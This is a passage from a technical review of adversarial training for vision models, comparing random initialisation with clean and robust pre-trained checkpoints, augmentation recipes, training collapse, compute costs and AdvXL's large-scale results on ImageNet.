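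Another explanation is that the checkpoint already contains usable features. A network that can recognise fur, wheels and feathers may only need to learn to rely less on features that an attacker can easily change. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training was faster from an ImageNet-21k checkpoint, which gives this explanation some support. But the clean accuracy of their Swin-B fell at first and only partly recovered, so adversarial training destroyed some of what the checkpoint contained.

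Other checkpoints were less useful. With SimMIM weights, the Swin-B's robust accuracy rose about as fast as it did from random weights. With CLIP weights, a ViT-B appeared to rebuild its features during training and ended up less robust than one trained from scratch. Pre-training on many images is therefore not enough to speed up adversarial training. The checkpoint that did speed it up had been trained on classification, so its features and last layer may have suited the task better, but differences in the three checkpoints' data and training methods could also explain the result.

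Giving a clean checkpoint a new random last layer before adversarial training could help show whether the checkpoint's benefit comes from its low starting loss or from its learned features. The starting loss on ordinary images would return to about 6.9, while the earlier layers would stay as they were. If most of the benefit survived, the features would be the better explanation.

Evidence is firmer that a checkpoint can make optimisation easier, whatever the reason. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, a ViT-B trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 underfitted, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training images. Starting from a clean ImageNet-1k checkpoint let it fit those images better and raised robust accuracy by about 20 points. A checkpoint from the larger ImageNet-21k dataset did slightly worse than the ImageNet-1k one.

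The wide ResNet of Hendrycks and colleagues had the opposite problem. Trained from scratch, it reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images but only 45.8% on the test images. Pre-training helped it generalise to new images. Researchers therefore need training accuracy as well as test accuracy to tell whether a checkpoint made training easier.

Clean checkpoints may also make the first epochs more stable, but they don't guarantee it. Mo and colleagues found that a ViT's gradients exploded at the start of adversarial training. Their ViT-B and DeiT-S both started from clean ImageNet-1k checkpoints, but without gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set maximum, they fell to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of random guessing. With clipping, they reached 48.33% and 47.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. Swin-B trained successfully either way and gained only 0.4 points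 from clipping.

Experiments have shown that some checkpoints speed up adversarial training and help certain networks fit their training images. Researchers can still only guess how much of this comes from low loss, usable features or smoother early updates.

A mathematical result also links initial weights to robustness, but under quite different conditions. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, proved an upper limit on how far an attack can move a network's output, averaged over inputs. For a simple feed-forward network with T layers, trained for t epochs, the limit is

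γ = ε · ∏ᵢ ( 2ᵗ ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ ‖W*⁽ⁱ⁾‖ )

Here ε is the size of the attack, W₀⁽ⁱ⁾ are the initial weights of layer i, and W*⁽ⁱ⁾ are the weights that training converges towards. Larger initial weights and more epochs both raise the limit. But a high upper limit doesn't prove that a network is fragile, and this one soon becomes too loose to be informative, because 2ᵗ is about 10¹⁵ after 50 epochs. Ennadir and colleagues note that small learning rates give a tighter limit. If the loss is also strongly convex, with a single minimum and no flat regions, the influence of the initial weights fades as training continues.

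The proofs cover graph networks and plain feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent. The main experiments compared ways of drawing random starting weights, using small citation graphs and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They did not include adversarially trained ImageNet transformers or pre-trained checkpoints, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a clean checkpoint will help a Swin.

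### When training from random weights collapses

A network adversarially trained from random weights sometimes learns almost nothing. Bai and colleagues met this problem when they trained DeiT-S for 100 epochs with one attack step per image and the model's usual heavy augmentation (RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another). Its robust accuracy was about 4% under a five-step PGD attack. They concluded that the attacks and heavy augmentation together had made the images too hard to learn from.

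Convolutional networks are affected too. When Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the same heavy augmentation, training became very unstable and sometimes collapsed. It also collapsed when they switched to AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, had a similar failure with ConvNeXt-T. Under heavy augmentation, its clean and robust accuracy both ended at 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. When they started from a clean checkpoint, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch.

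Adversarial training from random weights with heavy augmentation doesn't always collapse. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same DeiT-S this way and reached 32.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect the difference came from the learning-rate warmup, which lasted ten epochs in their training and five in Bai and colleagues'. Liu, Dong and colleagues also successfully trained Swin-S networks from scratch with heavy augmentation, though without CutMix and for 300 epochs.

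The available evidence suggests that adversarial training collapses from a combination of causes: images that are too hard, weights that have not yet learned anything useful, and optimiser settings that change those weights too quickly. Starting from a clean checkpoint removes the second cause, but there are other ways to avoid a collapse.

### Remedies that need no checkpoint

Bai and colleagues kept the heavy augmentation but raised its strength gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by moving RandAugment's distortion setting from 1 to 9. With this schedule, the DeiT-S's accuracy under the five-step attack rose from about 4% to about 44%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.50%. Training was also stable with the standard ResNet recipe, which uses a different optimiser and no heavy augmentation, but accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 8.4 points lower than with the gradual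 schedule.

Debenedetti and colleagues removed the heavy augmentation altogether. To find a better recipe they trained 32 small networks on 100 ImageNet classes, including all sixteen combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. Using all four gave 35.38% robust accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack, and using none of them gave 39.22%. Their final recipe for the full dataset has three parts:

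- The perturbation limit grows evenly from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs. Halfway through this period, for example, the attacker may change each colour value by only 2/255.
- Augmentation consists only of random resizing and cropping, horizontal flips and small colour changes.
- Weight decay is 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05.

They added these changes one at a time to a small XCiT with 26 million weights, which began with 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The growing limit added 0.66 points, weak augmentation 9.42 and stronger weight decay 3.00, bringing it to 41.78%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 71.68% to 72.34%. The largest XCiT also needed a stronger attack during training. With one attack step it reached only 43.78%, less than the medium-sized version, but with two it reached 47.60%, which set the 2022 record.

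The recipe helped other architectures too, though by very different amounts:

| Network | Robust accuracy, usual heavy recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% | 44.44% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% |

For ConvNeXt-T, the growing limit alone did not prevent the collapse. PoolFormer, which uses simple averaging in place of attention, collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5, even though that setting can improve other networks. Its result in the last column therefore uses 0.05.

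In ordinary training, the same light recipe lowered the clean accuracy of all four networks by 1.1 to 2.2 points. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacks already make training images harder, so heavy augmentation uses up capacity without improving generalisation enough to compensate. They also found that the quick attacks used in training succeeded more often against the XCiT trained with the light recipe. That model may have learned from stronger adversarial examples, although this doesn't prove they caused its higher accuracy.

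No general rule holds here, because Mixup made the Swin-S networks more robust and strong weight decay made them less robust. They trained for almost three times as long as the XCiTs and against three attack steps. Longer training may let a network benefit from harder images, but no experiment has compared the two recipes with everything else equal.

Weight decay of 0.5 also made results much worse when Singh and colleagues combined it with a clean checkpoint and heavy augmentation. Their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, and the corresponding ViT-S fell from 44.0% to 37.2%. Strong decay may erase useful weights from the checkpoint, or decay and heavy augmentation together may restrict the network too much.

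Because of these interactions, a single training recipe may not be fair to both random initialisation and pre-trained weights. Heavy augmentation can make random initialisation look unworkable even though it would have worked with a gentler recipe, and strong weight decay can make a pre-trained checkpoint look much less useful than it is.

### What a checkpoint costs

A rough way to compare training costs is to count forward and backward passes per training image. Ordinary training needs one per epoch and adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1, so the total is

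passes per image = clean epochs + adversarial epochs × (K + 1)

Two-step adversarial training takes three passes per epoch, so 50 epochs from random weights take 150 passes. Starting from a checkpoint trained for 300 clean epochs adds 300 passes, for a total of 450. That is enough computation for 150 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. Comparing 50-epoch runs from the two starting points therefore shows how much the checkpoint adds to a fixed amount of adversarial training, but not whether pre-training is the best use of computation.

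Counting clean pre-training can reverse a claim about efficiency. Singh and colleagues counted 150 passes for a ConvNeXt-T that started from a clean checkpoint, compared with 220 for the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues, which trained for 110 epochs with one attack step. The network from Singh and colleagues was also more robust, at 46.5% compared with 44.4%. But including 300 epochs of clean pre-training would raise its total to 450 passes, about twice that of the other network. The version with a convolutional stem had another 100 epochs of clean training, which brings its total to 550.

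For someone who downloads a published checkpoint, the relevant figure is still 150 passes, because somebody else has already done the 300 passes of clean training. If ten projects share the checkpoint, those 300 passes come to 30 per project. The full 450 is the relevant figure for measuring how much training a network needed to become robust.

Large pre-training datasets make the difference bigger. ImageNet-21k has about 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, so one epoch of pre-training on it counts as about 11 passes in the formula. For the Swin-B of Liu, Dong and colleagues, an ImageNet-21k checkpoint saved 200 epochs of three-step adversarial training, or 800 passes, which equals about 73 epochs of ImageNet-21k pre-training. A checkpoint that took more than 73 epochs to pre-train would therefore save computation overall only if several projects used it.

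## Experiments that change only the starting weights

The most direct way to measure what a checkpoint adds is to train the same network twice with the same adversarial training recipe, once from random weights and once from the checkpoint. Two studies from 2023 did this on ImageNet. In one, a clean checkpoint raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, while in the other the best checkpoint added 0.1 points. The first study trained for 50 epochs and the second for up to 300, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

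### Six small networks trained for 50 epochs

Singh and colleagues used six networks with 22 to 29 million weights each: a ConvNeXt-T, an isotropic ConvNeXt-S and a ViT-S, all with and without a convolutional stem. Each network trained for 50 epochs against two attack steps, with random cropping as the only augmentation. The checkpoints came from ordinary training on ImageNet-1k. AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images gave these results:

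| Network | Clean accuracy, random weights | Clean accuracy, checkpoint | Robust accuracy, random weights | Robust accuracy, checkpoint | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 64.2% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 42.2% | 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% | 68.0% | 31.7% | 38.9% | 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 62.1% | 69.5% | 33.5% | 41.8% | 8.3 |
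| ViT-S | 61.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% | 39.1% | 7.3 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 62.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 44.3% | 9.9 |

All six networks improved, and even the smallest gain was 225 of the 5,000 test images, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The isotropic networks gained the most. Singh and colleagues point out that isotropic networks are harder to train, which would make good starting weights more helpful.

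The isotropic networks seem to benefit more from a pre-trained checkpoint when they have a convolutional stem. However, the networks with this stem had also received 100 more epochs of ordinary training beforehand, which may account for some of their larger gain.

Clean accuracy rose about as much as robust accuracy, so the networks may have just recognised more images rather than resisted attacks better. An image counts as robust only if the network also labels the unaltered version correctly, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly labelled images that the network still labels correctly under attack. For the plain ConvNeXt-T, this share was 58% when training started from random weights and 60% when it started from the checkpoint. Had the share stayed at 58%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised robust accuracy to 40.2%, which accounts for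 3.1 of the 4.5 points gained. The checkpoint therefore helped the ConvNeXt-T mainly by letting it recognise more images. For the plain ViT-S, the share rose from 52% to 59%, and higher clean accuracy explains only 2.7 of the 7.3 points gained, so the checkpoint also made its correct answers harder for an attack to change.

Pre-training on more images made little further difference. Singh and colleagues repeated three of their later runs, which used heavy augmentation, starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on ImageNet-1k. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T scored 46.7% instead of 46.5%, and ViT-B scored 49.6% instead of 50.0%. After 300 epochs, ConvNeXt-T scored 48.3% instead of 48.6%. These differences amount to only 10 to 20 images and go in both directions.

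The checkpoint's effect on robustness to attacks not used in training varied much more between architectures. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2, it raised accuracy from 28.9% to 42.4% for the plain ConvNeXt-T and from 20.8% to 38.3% for the plain isotropic ConvNeXt. The plain ViT-S's accuracy fell slightly, from 35.5% to 34.5%, although it had gained 7.3 points under the usual ℓ∞ limit.

### Larger networks and longer training

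Liu, Dong and colleagues tested starting weights on Swin-B and ViT-B, which have three to four times as many weights as the networks above. They used three attack steps and their full recipe, and tested each network on 1,000 images with AutoAttack and with a 100-step PGD attack:

| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
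| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | Clean, ImageNet-21k | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | Self-supervised, SimMIM | 77.2% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | Image-text, CLIP | 69.0% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The network that started from ImageNet-21k weights beat the one that started from random weights by 0.1 points under AutoAttack, which is a single image, but trailed it by ten images under PGD. SimMIM's deficit of 14 images is also too small to mean much. Only the CLIP result is clear, with the network that started from CLIP weights classifying 69 fewer images correctly under attack than the one that started from random weights.

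Training curves measured with a ten-step PGD attack show that the ImageNet-21k checkpoint gave Swin-B a head start that is not visible in the final scores. The curve for SimMIM weights stayed close to the curve for random weights, and Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that what a network learns by filling in hidden parts of images is of little use for adversarial training.

They argue that CLIP's image network, once separated from the text network it was trained with, has to be rebuilt to suit adversarial training. This could explain a slow start, but it doesn't explain the low final score. Even if training had to replace everything the network had learned, it should end up about level with a randomly initialised one, not seven points below it. Something else may have lowered the score, such as a learning rate that didn't suit the CLIP weights or a shorter training run.

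Newer evidence also makes it less likely that learning from text is the problem. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks by adversarially training each one with two loss functions on six small image datasets, with settings tuned separately for each network. A ConvNeXt-B with CLIP pre-training ranked fourth among the 80 combinations of network and loss function. The datasets and architecture differ from those in the ImageNet test, but image-text weights can be a good starting point for adversarial training.

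### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in the source of the checkpoint and the number of attack steps, but neither matters much. Singh and colleagues got nearly the same results with ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k weights. When they trained a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem against three attack steps instead of two, robust accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

The smaller test sample could hide a modest effect. If the two Swin-B networks gave different results on 100 of the 1,000 images, chance could easily shift the gap between them by two points in either direction. A real gain of one or two points might go unnoticed, but a gain of 4.5 points probably would not.

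Architecture may explain part of the disagreement. Swin and ConvNeXt-T are both hierarchical, so ConvNeXt-T's gain of about 4.5 points is a better guide to Swin-B than the larger gains of the isotropic networks. The results for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-B still differ by more than four points. No architecture appears in both comparisons, because Singh and colleagues didn't have the computing budget to include Swin, and Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the ImageNet-21k checkpoint only on Swin.

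Augmentation probably matters too. The randomly initialised networks in the 50-epoch study were trained with only random crops. The Swin-B that started from random weights used a much richer recipe, which had added 6.9 points to the smaller Swin-S. A stronger baseline leaves less for a checkpoint to improve. The clean checkpoints in the 50-epoch study had also received heavy augmentation during their ordinary training, so some of the measured gain may come from that earlier augmentation.

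But the main cause is most likely the length of training. Singh and colleagues trained no network from random weights for more than 50 epochs. When they extended training to 300 epochs, using checkpoints and heavy augmentation, all six networks improved by 2.0 to 5.7 points, so 50 epochs were not enough even with a checkpoint. Networks starting from random weights presumably had at least as much room to improve.

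Other studies show that networks trained from random weights can do better than in these experiments. Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S, which has the same architecture as ViT-S, from random weights for 110 epochs with their light recipe. Singh and colleagues cite a ViT-B that Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, apparently from random weights.

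| Network | Random weights, 50 epochs | Clean checkpoint, 50 epochs | Random weights, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 44.4% (110 epochs) |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 37.9% (110 epochs) |
| ViT-B | Not tested | 50.0% (heavy augmentation) | 53.5% (300 epochs) |

When trained for longer from random weights, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B both did better than they did after 50 epochs from a checkpoint, and ViT-S came within 1.2 points of its checkpoint result. These comparisons aren't controlled, because the recipes differ in more than length. But they show that 37.1% and 31.8% are far below what these architectures can reach from random weights, so much of the advantage measured after 50 epochs may not last with longer training.

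Both studies are consistent with a clean checkpoint giving a network an advantage that is large after 50 epochs and small or absent after 300. This is better supported for hierarchical networks than for isotropic ones. Isotropic networks had the larger early advantage, but nobody has compared random weights with a clean supervised checkpoint for them over a long run on ImageNet. Training the ViT-S of Singh and colleagues from random weights for 300 epochs would be a good test, especially with a recipe that suits random weights. If it came close to the 44.0% that the same network reached from a checkpoint, the checkpoint's main benefit would be faster training.

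### Faster training or a higher final level

The training curves of Liu, Dong and colleagues seem to show that starting from pre-trained weights only shortens training, but that conclusion depends on how long each run lasted. Their appendix gives a schedule of 300 epochs for networks without pre-trained weights and no length for the others.

If the ImageNet-21k run also lasted 300 epochs, it stopped improving early, and the checkpoint made training faster without making the finished network more robust. If the run stopped at around 100 epochs, the network that started from the checkpoint matched the one that started from random weights with a third of the adversarial training, and another 200 epochs might have put it ahead.

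The learning rate gives a weak reason to suspect that the shorter run was used. The cosine schedule lowers the rate slowly at first, so at epoch 100 of 300 it is still about three quarters of its peak. Networks often gain a good deal of accuracy as the rate falls towards zero, so a network that had already caught up by then would normally be expected to finish ahead, but this one finished level. A shorter run could also help explain the poor CLIP result, since a network that had to rebuild its features would have had less time to do so.

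Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, studied the same question with total epochs held fixed, using small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. One version of each network had 100 epochs of adversarial training, while the other had 20 epochs of ordinary training followed by 80 of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the two were about equally robust under AutoAttack, at 36.23% and 36.21%, but the version with ordinary training first had higher clean accuracy (72.97% compared with 70.16%). It also took about 17% less time to train, because ordinary epochs need no attacks. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the version with ordinary training first was slightly less robust.

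They also varied how many of the epochs were ordinary ones:

| Ordinary epochs | Adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 90 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 80 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 70 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 60 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 40 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

Ordinary training could replace up to 30 epochs of adversarial training without reducing robustness, but it never raised robust accuracy by more than 0.3 points. The networks became robust within a few epochs of switching to adversarial training, much as the Swin-B with ImageNet-21k weights did. This supports the view that ordinary training speeds up adversarial training without raising final robustness. However, the baseline was fairly weak, scoring about 41% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, roughly five points less than the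 larger network that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained from scratch in 2019. A stronger recipe, or a dataset as large as ImageNet, might give a different result.

None of the ImageNet comparisons matches total computation, including the checkpoint's own training. The plain ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues used three times as much computation with a checkpoint as without. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights used about half as much as the checkpoint version, but scored 2.8 points higher than that version did with basic augmentation. The ViT-B trained for 300 epochs used twice as much computation as the checkpoint version it beat by 3.5 points. For the Swin-B with ImageNet-21k weights, the total depends on the length of the run, which is not stated, and on the computation used for pre-training.

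### How a checkpoint makes heavy augmentation usable

Measuring a checkpoint with basic augmentation leaves out one of its main benefits, since heavy augmentation had made ConvNeXt training fail from random weights. Singh and colleagues combined checkpoints with heavy augmentation on all six networks, first for 50 epochs and then for 300:

| Network, starting from a checkpoint | Basic augmentation, 50 epochs | Heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | Heavy augmentation, 300 epochs |
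|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint improved the plain ConvNeXt-T by 4.5 points, and heavy augmentation then added another 4.9, taking it from 37.1% to 46.5%. The second gain would not have been possible without the checkpoint. If heavy augmentation had been added first, it would have seemed to do serious harm, and the checkpoint would have seemed to produce a very large gain. It therefore makes little sense to divide the total gain of 9.4 points between the two changes.

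Within 50 epochs, heavy augmentation benefited only the hierarchical networks, while the isotropic ones changed by less than half a point. Singh and colleagues think that heavy augmentation makes the learning problem harder, so isotropic networks need more training to benefit. The large gains after 300 epochs fit this explanation but don't prove it. No network was trained for 300 epochs with basic augmentation, so longer training alone might have produced the same gains.

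The amount of augmentation also affected the comparison. Singh and colleagues tried a middle level, close to the light recipe's. That level adds horizontal flips and colour changes to random cropping. With a checkpoint and a convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-T scored 42.2% with basic augmentation, 45.3% with the middle level and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. ViT-S with the same setup scored 44.3%, 43.6% and 44.0%. A study that used only one level of augmentation could therefore rank either network first.

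The 9.4-point benefit also depends on what someone without a checkpoint would do instead. The network that started from a checkpoint and used heavy augmentation is only 2.1 points ahead of the ConvNeXt-T that reached 44.4% from random weights with the light recipe. This 2.1-point gap is closer to the benefit when each starting point gets a recipe that suits it. The 9.4 points apply when adversarial training is limited to 50 epochs and one particular set of recipes.

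Heavy augmentation does not always require a pre-trained checkpoint. Singh and colleagues suggest that the ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal succeeded without one partly because a long training run allowed a slower learning-rate warm-up. A checkpoint therefore seems most useful for training small networks in short runs.

### Evidence from smaller datasets

Mo and colleagues make the strongest case for pre-training in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, where they conclude that a ViT needs pre-training to fit the training data during adversarial training. They trained a ViT-B for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, starting from clean ImageNet weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. The results on Imagenette followed the same pattern.

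These gains are larger than any on ImageNet, but the ImageNet-1k weights used for CIFAR-10 had been trained on over a million other photographs, while the checkpoints in the 50-epoch study added no new images. The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that a ViT struggles with a small dataset and no pre-training, but we can't infer from it how much a checkpoint helps when the training set is already large.

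Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, but its newer version reshuffles the training and validation images, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet-1k may already have seen some of the test images with their labels. Mo and colleagues therefore used the older version, which keeps the original split.

They also found that doubling the training from 40 to 80 epochs didn't help ViT-B or Swin-B, and may have made them less robust. But Singh and colleagues found that all six networks improved with longer training on ImageNet. The size of the dataset may explain the difference, because a network sees each image in a small training set many more times and can start to memorise it.

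Mo and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet-1k, but to save time they started from pre-trained weights and ran only ten epochs. Their ViT-B reached 28.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and their Swin-B 37.9%. They then added two techniques that weaken the attack during the early epochs, one by ignoring part of the gradient and the other by removing the changes to some patches. These raised ViT-B by 5.8 points and Swin-B by 0.7. The easier start helped the isotropic ViT-B more, as the checkpoints did in the 50-epoch study. ViT-B gained this much even though it started from a checkpoint, so the checkpoint had not removed all of its early difficulties.

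Training for only ten epochs may also explain why the Swin-B that Mo and colleagues submitted to RobustBench scored so far below the Swin-B of Liu, Dong and colleagues. If the submitted network came from the ten-epoch runs, as its similar score suggests, it had ten epochs of adversarial training rather than the usual 300, a difference too large for a good checkpoint to make up.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

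Recent studies have not filled the gap on ImageNet. *S2O* (2026) proposes an addition to adversarial training and tests it with ViT-B and DeiT-S on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using the same 40-epoch schedule as Mo and colleagues. All of these networks start from ImageNet-1k weights as part of the standard set-up, so the experiment does not test the effect of pre-training.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares many more checkpoints but includes no randomly initialised networks and doesn't train on ImageNet. It warns that findings about networks trained from scratch may not carry over to pre-trained ones. In its results, the best type of checkpoint also depended on the length of training. After 50 epochs, the best network had started from a clean supervised checkpoint, but after five epochs, the top three had all started from robust checkpoints.

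*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four networks from Liu, Dong and colleagues and reports that three of them, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, trained for 300 epochs. In the original appendix, 300 epochs is the schedule for networks without pre-trained weights, so this would fit a random start for the Swin-L ranked second in RobustBench. Indirect evidence suggests instead that it started from an ImageNet-21k checkpoint. But the newer paper may only be repeating the appendix's default settings, and a network with pre-trained weights could also have trained for 300 epochs.

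## Checkpoints that carry more data or earlier adversarial training

Clean checkpoints speed up adversarial training on ImageNet, but in long runs they have added little or nothing to final robust accuracy, even when the weights came from ImageNet-21k. Pre-training can also include attacks or use far more images. AdvXL, the method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, does both, and its largest network scored more than 11 points above the best Swin-L of the time. MIMIR, which includes attacks but adds no images, produced the Swin-L that now ranks first in RobustBench.

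### AdvXL starts with small images

Adversarial training on a billion images would normally take far too much computation. Wang and co-authors made it feasible by splitting the training into a long, computationally light stage and a short, computationally intensive one.

In the low-compute stage, the network trains on images of 112 by 112 pixels against a single-step PGD attack. A ViT with 16-pixel patches turns each image into 49 tokens instead of 196, so each pass takes about a quarter of the compute. Training with one attack step also needs half as many passes as training with three. Together, these changes reduce the compute per image to about an eighth.

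The second stage uses more compute per image, with 224 by 224 pixels and three attack steps, but trains on only 38.4 million images, counting repeats. It starts from a robust checkpoint, the weights produced by the first stage.

To choose these settings, Wang and co-authors trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-1k in several ways and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack. They compared shrinking the images with hiding part of them:

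| Images in the cheap stage | Computation per pass | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| One block visible, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches visible, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images probably works best because a small picture still shows the whole object. Using three attack steps in the low-compute stage doubled that stage's computation and gave the same 52.5%. The high-compute stage made the biggest difference. Without it the network scored only 39.3%, and using the same computation to train on more small images gave a much worse result.

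### Training on captions

Most images on the web have captions but no class labels. AdvXL handles them in the same way as CLIP, except that the text network is already trained and stays fixed. The image network learns to give each picture a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. For image i, the loss is

−log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ]

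Here uᵢ is the vector of image i, vⱼ is the vector of caption j, and τ is a learned scale. The full loss also includes a corresponding term that compares each caption with all the images. Suppose an image's scores (u · v / τ) are 5 for its own caption and 3 and 1 for two others. The fraction is then 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If an attack changes the scores to 3.5, 4 and 1, the fraction falls to 0.37 and the loss rises to 1.0. Training then updates the image network on the attacked image, as in ordinary adversarial training.

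Wang and co-authors list their networks as starting without pre-trained weights, but this is true only of the image network. The text network had already been trained on large numbers of captioned images. The size of the text network made almost no difference to robust accuracy.

### What the extra images contributed

AdvXL was tested with three larger collections in addition to ImageNet-1k. The version of ImageNet-21k used here has about 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion, filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion. All the networks below finished with the same compute-intensive training stage, and their scores were again measured under 20-step PGD.

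| Network | Added dataset | Images in the cheap stage, with repeats | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
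| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The ViT-L with 256 million training images provides the clearest test of extra data. Adding ImageNet-21k raised its robust accuracy by 1.4 points with no additional training. Training three times as long on the larger dataset added another 2.2 points, whereas longer training on ImageNet-1k alone had brought diminishing returns. Clean pre-training on ImageNet-21k gave no such gain in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, so extra images may help more when they are used in adversarial training. But those experiments used smaller networks, and nobody has compared clean and adversarial pre-training on ImageNet-21k with the same network.

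Larger networks also needed more data to justify their extra computation. ViT-H used more than three times the computation of ViT-L but was only 0.2 points ahead on ImageNet-1k. With ImageNet-21k and the longer schedule, it was 2.2 points ahead.

More data also changed the order of the architectures. On ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2% and ViT-B 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ViT-L scored 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. Swin is missing from this comparison because Wang and co-authors could not train it effectively on 112-pixel images without changing its design. Images of that size leave only a 3 by 3 grid in Swin's last stage, which is smaller than its 7 by 7 attention window. AdvXL therefore provides no evidence of how Swin would perform with a billion images.

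### Eleven points above Swin-L

The two largest networks had a third training stage on 6.4 million images of 336 by 336 pixels. The ViT-H then scored 69.8% under AutoAttack, and the ViT-g, which has about a billion weights, scored 71.0%. The previous record was 59.6%, set by the Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues, so the ViT-g, a plain ViT, beat it by 11.4 points.

The margin doesn't show that ViT is a better design than Swin, because the ViT-g has five times as many weights, used about 12 times as much computation, and trained on roughly a thousand times as many different images as ImageNet-1k contains. Trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the ViT-L scored 54.7% under PGD, well below Swin-L's score under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

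Image resolution accounts for a small part of the margin. The ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD before the 336-pixel stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack after it, so this stage probably added at least 1.6 points. Larger test images can help even without more training. The robust accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, which has a convolutional stem, rose from 56.1% to 57.3% when they tested it at 256 pixels instead of 224. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, but in this case the extra detail improved the network's accuracy by more than the attacker could reduce it.

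RobustBench's downloadable ImageNet table doesn't include AdvXL, whose two largest networks would take the first two places. The weights are public, and the admission rules in *RobustBench* don't limit training data or network size, so the most likely reason for the omission is that nobody has submitted the networks. Swin therefore ranks first only among the networks in the table.

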